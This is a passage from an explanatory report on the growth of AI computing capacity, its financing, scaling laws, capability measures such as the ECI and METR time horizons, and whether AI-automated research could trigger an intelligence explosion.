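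Local opposition may be a more serious obstacle than engineering. According to one count in the Hindustan Times article, protests and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American data-centre projects in 2025. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to ban data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but lawmakers in more than ten other states were considering similar measures. A company can usually build somewhere else, which delays it by months but doesn't reduce the world's total computing capacity by much. The reduction would be much larger if many states and countries refused at the same time.

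### Construction times

Larger investments take longer to produce any computing. In an essay, Epoch AI estimated the following lead times from the decision to invest to the use of the machines.

| Investment | What it pays for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
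| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The essay argues that growth will slow because investors don't want to commit a trillion dollars at once. They would rather pay for one step, see what it earns and then decide about the next, and the wait between steps grows by roughly a year with each tenfold increase in scale. At the time of the essay, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but the longer waits would delay it until about 2035.

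The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, so it hadn't waited for investors to become more cautious. Companies have also built faster than the essay predicted. The essay gave late 2029 or 2030 as the opening date for Meta's Hyperion site, but Epoch AI later projected that the site would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. However, the 15-month gap before the next record site is what longer lead times would produce.

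Long lead times also make growth harder to stop in the short run. When companies made their plans for 2026, they had already started building many of the sites due to open in 2027. In his interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the $600 billion that four technology companies planned to spend in 2026 would be enough to rent about 50 gigawatts for a year, far more than they would switch on that year. Much of the money presumably pays for capacity that will open later. A cut in spending in 2027 might therefore have little effect on total capacity until 2028 or 2029.

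### Money

Growth in capacity is the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in computing per dollar. In 2025 the big cloud companies increased their capital spending (on buildings and equipment) by about 70%. If a dollar also buys 30 to 49% more computing each year, capacity grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3 to 1.7 × 1.49, or 2.2 to 2.5 a year. This agrees well with the chip sales. For additions to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spending has to keep growing by about 70 to 90% a year.

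Synergy Research Group's independent count, *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025), reported that the largest operators spent $142 billion in the third quarter of 2025, almost 180% more than three years earlier. That averages about 41% growth a year, which is slower than the pace described above, so growth must have sped up recently.

Large technology companies used to pay for most new computing capacity out of their ordinary profits, but that is ending. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in, in the third quarter of the year. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to cover the difference. Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had already raised more than $100 billion in debt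 by the spring.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance this growth. Broadcom, which helps Google and OpenAI make their own chips, has joined the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first instalment was $35 billion for a one-gigawatt project. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion. In August, Epoch AI studied Anthropic's plans and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

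Demand also gives lenders some reason for confidence. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its models at busy times, and OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free up chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimated that demand for running models was growing much faster than the supply of computing. A shortage is a good sign for anyone selling computing, but customers may still not pay enough to cover the cost of the buildings. Satariano and colleagues note that the railway and dot-com booms both ended in crashes, although the technology proved useful.

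Even if nothing goes wrong, exponential growth in computing capacity becomes hard to finance before 2030. Epoch AI suggests AI capital spending might be about $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. If it then grew 70% a year, it would reach $4.9 trillion in 2030, or more than 4% of present world output. To fund that, investors would have to believe that AI was about to make the whole economy much larger. Finance is therefore a weak limit for the next year or two, but probably the strongest one by 2030 unless AI speeds up economic growth that much.

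### The laboratories' share

The leading AI developers' computing capacity has grown faster than the world's. OpenAI's data centres used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its newer chips were also more efficient, its computing capacity quadrupled each year. Epoch AI estimated the capacity that five developers used in December 2025. The last column shows its best estimates as shares of 16 million H100-equivalents, the higher of its figures for chips in operation.

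| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used about 38% of the total. If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, their share was about half.

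A developer can grow faster than the world only by taking a larger share of it, and no share can exceed 100%. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five. But if the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest, the share grows 1.6-fold a year and reaches 80% in about three years. Starting from the end of 2025, that would be the end of 2028.

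The two companies would have to slow down well before they owned or rented everything, because Google, Meta and other buyers want chips too. OpenAI's forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 already implies slower growth. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean power growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold before.

This argument matters for forecasts of very capable AI because they often extrapolate the growth of the leading developers' computing capacity rather than the world's. Once a developer can no longer increase its share of the world's capacity, it can keep quadrupling its own only if the whole industry does the same. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year, even with better chips. The leading developers' growth therefore seems likely to slow around 2028 or 2029. Their capacity would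 still grow, but at closer to the industry's pace, and they could still improve their models by using their machines more efficiently.

### What would show a slowdown

Shipments of new chips should give the earliest evidence. For additions to reach 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, chip makers need to ship about 22 million in the second half of the year, twice as many as in the first. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters, to a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. But Nvidia is much larger, so the total depends mostly on how quickly it can deliver Rubin chips. Growth at the same rate in 2027 would require about 83 million H100-equivalents, or about 21 million a quarter, which is more than the whole industry had sold up to the end of 2025.

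Spending plans for 2027 will help indicate how fast computing capacity will grow further ahead. Spending increases of 70 to 90% would be consistent with additions to capacity that keep growing 2.5-fold. Increases of 30% would slow that growth to between 1.7- and 1.9-fold, which is still exponential but gives a much smaller total by 2030. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has said the company's AI business could double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. That would be fast, though slower than the 221% growth in its AI chip revenue over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

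The opening dates of large sites can help show which limit is slowing growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's site in Abilene and the QTS site in Cedar Rapids each to reach about a million H100-equivalents in October or November. One late building would mean little, but if many finished buildings stood half empty, the shortage would be of chips or memory. If chips sat in storage for lack of buildings or power, the limit would be construction or electricity. If companies cancelled sites while chips and power were available, they would probably have run short of money or customers.

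## How much capability more computing buys

A developer with more chips can train a larger model, let its model reason for longer on each task, or run more copies of it at once. Each can make AI more capable, but the returns differ a lot, and a better method can sometimes raise capability as much as adding a great many chips.

### Larger training runs

One result of a larger training run is fairly predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

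L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and a describe the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B and b the extra loss from limited text. All four are constants that the researchers estimated.

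Everything above E is reducible error. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing, C, has to choose between a larger model and more text. If it makes the best choice, both parts of the reducible error shrink at the same rate:

reducible error is proportional to C^(−ab/(a + b))

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at about 0.339 and b at about 0.285, which makes the exponent −0.155. Ten times the computing therefore cuts the reducible error by about 30% (10^−0.155 ≈ 0.70). Halving that error takes about 90 times the computing.

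These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart. They noticed that margins of error as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. The program that fitted the constants had stopped too early, as one of the original researchers later confirmed. With the corrected exponents, about 0.348 and 0.366, ten times the computing cuts the reducible error by 34%, and halving that error takes about 50 times the computing.

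The 34% cut applies only to the reducible part of the loss, which is a small share of the total. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their ideas on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The corrected formula gives it a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Ten times the computing would lower the total to 1.92, a drop of less than 3%. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only about 16%.

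It is hard to tell from such numbers what a model will be able to do. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a calculation, and a new model gives the right answer a probability of 99% where the old one gave it 1%. That improvement lowers the average loss by only ln(99) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.005, which is less than a tenth of the improvement in the Chinchilla example. A developer could see the loss fall exactly as expected and still not know whether the model had learned an important skill, such as arithmetic or hacking, or had only improved at something trivial, such as spelling surnames.

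The formula's predictions also get worse as the gap in computing grows between the models used to fit it and the models it is applied to, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). Grok 4's training run was almost 900 times as large as Chinchilla's. A run 400 times larger still, which may be feasible by 2030, would cut the reducible error by a further 60 to 66% if the formula held, but nobody has tested it anywhere near that scale.

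Chinchilla is an example of what a better method can do. Training it took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much training text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, more than seven percentage points better than Gopher. By the corrected formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the computation, so the better method had roughly the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

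### Longer reasoning on each task

A trained model can often do better if it writes out more reasoning before it answers. Epoch AI lists scores of 66%, 77% and 80% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores presumably differ because the testers allowed different amounts of reasoning. The two scores listed for OpenAI's GPT-5 are both 85%, so extra reasoning doesn't always help.

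The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that gains of this kind are costly. Developers use reinforcement learning, which is training on graded attempts, to teach models to reason. According to Epoch AI, Ord thinks that more of this training mainly increases the cost of running the models, and that this added cost will persist. A developer pays for training once but pays for the reasoning every time someone uses the model.

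Writing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, or about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters. If the model writes 50,000 tokens per answer instead of 500, it uses about 10^16 more FLOP per answer. At a billion answers a day, the extra reasoning would use roughly as much computation in 50 days as the whole Grok 4 training run.

Developers can reduce the computation needed to run a model by making it smaller and training it for much longer than the scaling law recommends. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget, and lists a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Training it took slightly more computation than training Chinchilla, and by the corrected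 formula its reducible error should be about 30% higher. But it needs only about a ninth as much computation to write each token, which could easily outweigh the drawbacks for a popular product.

Ord's argument is strongest if each improvement requires multiplying the amount of reasoning. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test and gains ten percentage points each time it uses ten times as many tokens. It then needs 1,000 times as many tokens to reach 80%. A company might pay for that many tokens to get a valuable scientific result, but not to answer customers' emails.

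Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord's framing was useful, but that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast and there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a thousandfold increase in cost would be offset in about three years at the slow end and about one year at the fast end.

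These positions can be reconciled. Any particular ability soon becomes cheap, as Denain argued, but the newest abilities can stay expensive because developers keep moving on to harder problems. If so, a dangerous new ability would probably appear first at a few companies with a lot of computing, then spread to people with much less. The interval might be short, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model only six to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks in October 2026.

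### More copies at once

Running more copies of a model lets a company do more work in the same time. It can also help with problems that a single copy would usually fail to solve, if somebody can recognise a correct answer. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one copy succeeds is 63% with 100 copies and 99% with 500. But even a million copies may fail if they all lack the same piece of knowledge.

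Programming, mathematics and hacking suit this approach because a computer can often check the result. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an offline experiment with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. It failed to do the same for Google's Chrome. At that price, $1 million would pay for about 1,000 attacks, and an attacker could test each one automatically. More copies are much less useful for judging a long-term plan, because nobody can try a thousand versions of the plan to see which works.

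The number of copies a company can run depends on its chips' memory as well as their speed. If each agent's record of its work takes up 10 gigabytes, a chip with 140 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 14 agents' records, and fewer if it also stores part of the model. Doubling the speed of the chip's arithmetic wouldn't raise that limit.

This is the main reason the world's capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the 4.6-fold estimate has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. It assumes that an agent already has a record of 262,000 tokens and that the model reads about 1,000 new tokens per request. Agents with much shorter records would gain less from the extra memory.

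Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which followed the H100 and H200 as the company's main line, supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents but 50% of the raw computing. Growth has probably begun to slow as the switch to Blackwell nears its end. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total.

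The number of agents this allows is much less certain. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, now measures how many coding agents a system can run per megawatt while still responding quickly enough. Such tests should give better estimates than calculations based on a chip's theoretical speed.

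### Capability sped up while hardware growth slowed

To compare progress with the growth of hardware, we need a measure of capability that covers several years. Single benchmarks aren't much use for this because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The table gives some of Epoch AI's scores.

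| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The scores come from different editions of the index, so differences of a few points don't mean much. Epoch AI gave Astra 166 in September and 169 in November. The points have no natural meaning, so a ten-point gain at the top of the scale may be more or less useful than one at the bottom. A single overall score also doesn't show a model's particular strengths. In September, Astra had the highest overall score but did worse than Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

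Even so, progress has sped up since early 2024. The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions reported that, in Epoch AI's analysis, the best score rose by about 8.2 points a year before then and 15.5 afterwards. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, although Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that it was "just one data point".

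Hardware growth didn't speed up in the same way, and the amount of computing capacity being added has grown more slowly since the surge of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 1.4 years, so each tenfold increase coincided with a gain of about 12 points on the index before 2024 and about 22 points afterwards. If larger training runs were the only cause of progress, each tenfold increase would have had to become nearly twice as effective.

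The most likely explanation is that developers learned to train models to reason. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These gains still depend partly on hardware, because reasoning uses a lot of computing when the model runs. Some of the progress in 2024 and 2025 may also have come from the surge of chip sales in 2023, since it takes time after a chip is sold to train a model on it.

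Comparing two of OpenAI's models gives a more direct test. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scored higher on both GPQA Diamond (85% versus 69%) and SimpleBench, a test of common sense (57% versus 35%). OpenAI had used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text.

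This makes the size of the largest training run a poor guide to which model is best. But Epoch AI didn't expect OpenAI to save computing this way again with GPT-6. A developer that moves computing from one stage of training to another will also eventually want more computing for both stages.

Methods and hardware are also not independent causes, because companies need chips to discover better methods. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, and Epoch AI has since found that some other developers spent less than half of their research computing budgets on final training runs. A company with more chips can test more ideas, so some of the progress in methods is an indirect result of more hardware.

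### The falling price of a given ability

Algorithmic efficiency is measured by the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which should help separate better methods from more hardware. Forecasters often assume that the computing needed for training falls about threefold a year. The cost of running a model falls far faster, by 9 to 900 times a year according to Epoch AI. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because running costs also reflect cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between suppliers.

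Cheaper chips explain only a little of this fall. Computing per dollar improves by about 30 to 49% a year, so even if costs fall ninefold a year, the slowest estimate, other improvements must account for a factor of six or seven. The enormous range of estimates probably has more to do with the choice of milestone. The first model to reach a new level is often large and wasteful, and a much smaller one may match it within months. Once an ability is cheap, there is less waste left to remove. Stewart reported that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology.

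The price that matters to a customer is the price of a finished job, which can move differently from the price of a token. Suppose that the price per token falls to a tenth, but a new model writes 20 times as many tokens. Each attempt now costs twice as much. If the success rate rises from 30% to 90%, the cost of each completed job falls:

old cost per success = 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3

new cost per success = 2 ÷ 0.9 = 2.2

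The saving is a third rather than nine tenths, and it would be even smaller if a person had to check every attempt. The price per token can therefore fall very far without the cost of useful work falling as much.

Falling prices weaken any plan to limit AI by limiting chips alone. Even if the world's computing capacity stopped growing, people could do more with it each year. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models' performance became available on consumer hardware within a year. A limit on chips might still slow the most advanced work considerably, since developers need large numbers of chips for their experiments.

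### How long a task AI can finish

Benchmark scores don't show whether a model can work alone for hours. METR's time horizon measures this more directly. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on the tasks many times and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in the skilled person's time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model itself may take much less time.

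In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is about 12 hours, and its estimate for a preview of Claude Mythos, which it evaluated in March, is "at least 16 hours". The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March then reduced recent values by up to 20%, and the UK AI Security Institute later found a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. After a year of growth from 16 hours, the horizon would be about seven working weeks if it doubled every 89 days, but only about three if it doubled every four months.

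METR's 80% horizon for the Mythos preview is much shorter, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If we assume the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, we can draw the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve through both points and read off other success rates.

| Success rate | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours |
| 95% | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

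The last three rows are extrapolations, and METR's tasks may have too many flaws to measure 99% reliability. But the rows show why a model can be impressive in tests and still need constant checking in an office. Low reliability is less reassuring when it comes to misuse and hacking, since an attacker may need to succeed only once in many attempts.

The measure's main weakness is now its ceiling. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short for the newest models. If a test had only ten tasks of a certain length and a model completed five, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. On the curve above, its horizon could then be anywhere from a fifth of that length to five times that length.

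A horizon is also an average over different kinds of task. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the model with a horizon of about 12 hours, had rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program without help, which Epoch AI thought would take a human engineer weeks. Copying an existing program is unusually well defined, because the model can repeatedly compare its version with the original. Models will probably manage very long tasks of this kind well before they can be trusted with vague ones, such as running a department.

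### How to separate hardware from methods

An experiment with four training runs could separate the effect of hardware from that of methods. A developer would train two models with the methods of 2023 and two with those of 2026, in each case giving one model the amount of computing typical of 2023 and the other the amount typical of 2026. It would then test all four with the same allowance for reasoning. Most of the improvement would be due to hardware if the old methods did nearly as well as the new ones with the larger amount of computing, and to methods if they did much worse.

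The results would probably fall in between, because some methods may help only in large models. That makes the experiment expensive, since small runs could miss the most important improvements. No company has an obvious reason to spend that much on training an out-of-date model. Developers could, at much lower cost, publish how much computing went into each new model, including experiments and post-training, and how many tokens it used on each test. Researchers could then compare models that differ in one respect but are otherwise similar.

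Without such figures, the best evidence may come when the leading developers' computing starts to grow more slowly, perhaps around 2028. If the ECI kept rising by 14 or 15 points a year for some time afterwards, hardware would look less important than many forecasts assume, but it would look more important if progress soon slowed too. By then AI might be doing much of the research into better methods, which would make even this comparison hard to interpret.

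## Whether AI research now speeds itself up

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has recently risen by 14 or 15 points a year. At that pace it would gain about 60 more points by the end of 2030, somewhat more than the 48-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. If AI doubled the pace of research but sped it up no further, models would reach the same level around the end of 2028. If every improvement made the next one arrive sooner, they could reach it much earlier. Since hardware growth will probably slow before 2030, the argument that AI could become uncontrollable within a few years depends heavily on this feedback loop.

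### Good's idea and a simple model

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute that this is certain, because even if machines did all the research, progress might become slower and slower if good ideas became hard enough to find.

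A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and suppose that

A = (cumulative research effort)^r

Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that the effort put in each month is proportional to A. To double A, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but the AI researchers now supply effort twice as fast:

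time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
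| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 7 years | 27 years |

With r at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that the model predicts infinitely good software after about four and a half years. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, but nobody knows how far away the limit is.

An r below 1 is less reassuring than the table suggests. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If this initially made progress ten times as fast, then even with r at 0.7, software would double five times in about six months, making it 32 times better before the slowdown became obvious.

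### Estimating r

When software quality and research effort both grow steadily, we can estimate r by comparing their growth rates:

r = ln(yearly growth of software quality) ÷ ln(yearly growth of effort)

Eth and Davidson measured quality mainly by algorithmic efficiency, because researchers can quantify it. One study had found that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months. Another had found that the cost of running them halved about every four months, but part of that drop came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a doubling time midway between the two, six months, which is fourfold growth a year. They measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts r above 1.

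Other estimates of efficiency lead to quite different results. Cunningham and colleagues collected several, and assumed that research effort, including computing for experiments, about triples each year. The last column shows the formula's result for each estimate.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
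| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, an older estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Eth and Davidson's compromise | 4 times | 1.3 |
| All stages of training, highest estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

If effort only doubled each year, every value of r would be about 60% higher. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether the true value is above or below 1. The record of software outside AI doesn't help much either. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many kinds of algorithm, which found that nearly half had barely improved in several decades, while about a quarter had taken less than a year, on average, to double in efficiency.

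All these figures come from a period when companies were adding both researchers and chips. In the simple model only the number of researchers grows, so an r estimated from that period may be too high for the model.

### The computing bottleneck

Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

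How serious this is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Extra researchers can sometimes make up for scarce computing by designing experiments more carefully or by picking better ideas to test. At the other extreme, researchers and computing would be like drivers and buses, where another driver is no use without another bus. Economists often use this formula:

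effort = (½ × computing^p + ½ × researchers^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/elasticity

Here the two inputs start at 1 and matter equally. The table shows what happens if the number of researchers grows 1,000-fold and computing stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330 times |
| 1 | about 32 times |
| 0.5 | about 2 times |
| 0 | none |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers can speed up research only up to a limit. The feedback loop would then stall unless ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, and they usually become harder to find.

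Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are good substitutes.

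The paper's main calculation gave an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing of 2.58, high enough for a software-only explosion to be possible. A second calculation gave −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the paper's model, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and computing can't replace each other at all.

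The two calculations give different results because they measure computing differently. The main one measures it in operations. The price of an operation fell, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, as one would expect if they were using it in place of people. The other measures it in experiments nearly as large as the company's best model. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments and spent a smaller share of their money on people, which suggests that they had no substitute for large experiments.

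Whitfill and Wu don't say which calculation is right, and their data couldn't settle it. They had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, which points to a very different ratio. The assumption weakens the second calculation most, because it makes the number of large experiments constant by definition.

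Whether AI research can speed itself up depends mainly on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Eth and Davidson think computing power may become less of a bottleneck as algorithms improve, since the same chips can then run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also make the best model effectively larger, so the number of experiments that can be run at that scale doesn't change. On their account, the feedback loop could overcome this limit only if AI researchers became steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. The estimates of efficiency growth give some reason to doubt that they will, since efficiency has improved faster in large models than in small ones, and improvements that work only at large scale are hard to find with small experiments.

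An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing is already scarce. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week the computing assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%, while the computing assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. The episode doesn't measure the elasticity, but it makes it harder to believe that many extra researchers could make up for a lack of extra chips.

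Training time may also limit how fast AI research can speed itself up. If each generation of models takes three months to train, AI researchers can produce only four generations a year, however quickly they think of improvements. They could shorten the training runs or improve models after training, but they would lose some of the gain either way.

### AI's share of the work

The companies' own figures show that AI does a rapidly growing amount of their research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. InfoCom reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and says that people supervised only the general direction of this work.

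Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may rate a similar model's work too highly. AI's share can also rise without AI replacing anyone. If people still do the same 100 units of research and AI adds 35 units that nobody would otherwise have done, AI's share is 26%. The extra work might be valuable, or it might be mostly tests that were not worth a person's time.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every human workday. Before June, the ratio had been below one. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used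 more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, which comes to more than $150,000 over 250 working days, about as much as a good salary. The heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day.

OpenAI's data also show where people are still needed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had also grown a lot.

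Evidence from outside the companies is less favorable to AI. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) draws lessons from four attempts to have AI do research on its own. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper found that AI was weak both at judging which ideas were worth pursuing and at carrying them out. Four attempts are a very small sample, and newer models may do better.

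Judgement may not remain a weakness for long. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic test that compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and a preview of Claude Mythos did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports similarly quick progress in rerunning the code behind a published paper and confirming its results, which is a more routine skill. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they were scoring near the maximum on the test.

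### Why faster work yields less progress

Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time, a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic reached this limit when Claude began to write code faster than people could review it.

Suppose AI makes half of a research project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged:

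overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8 times

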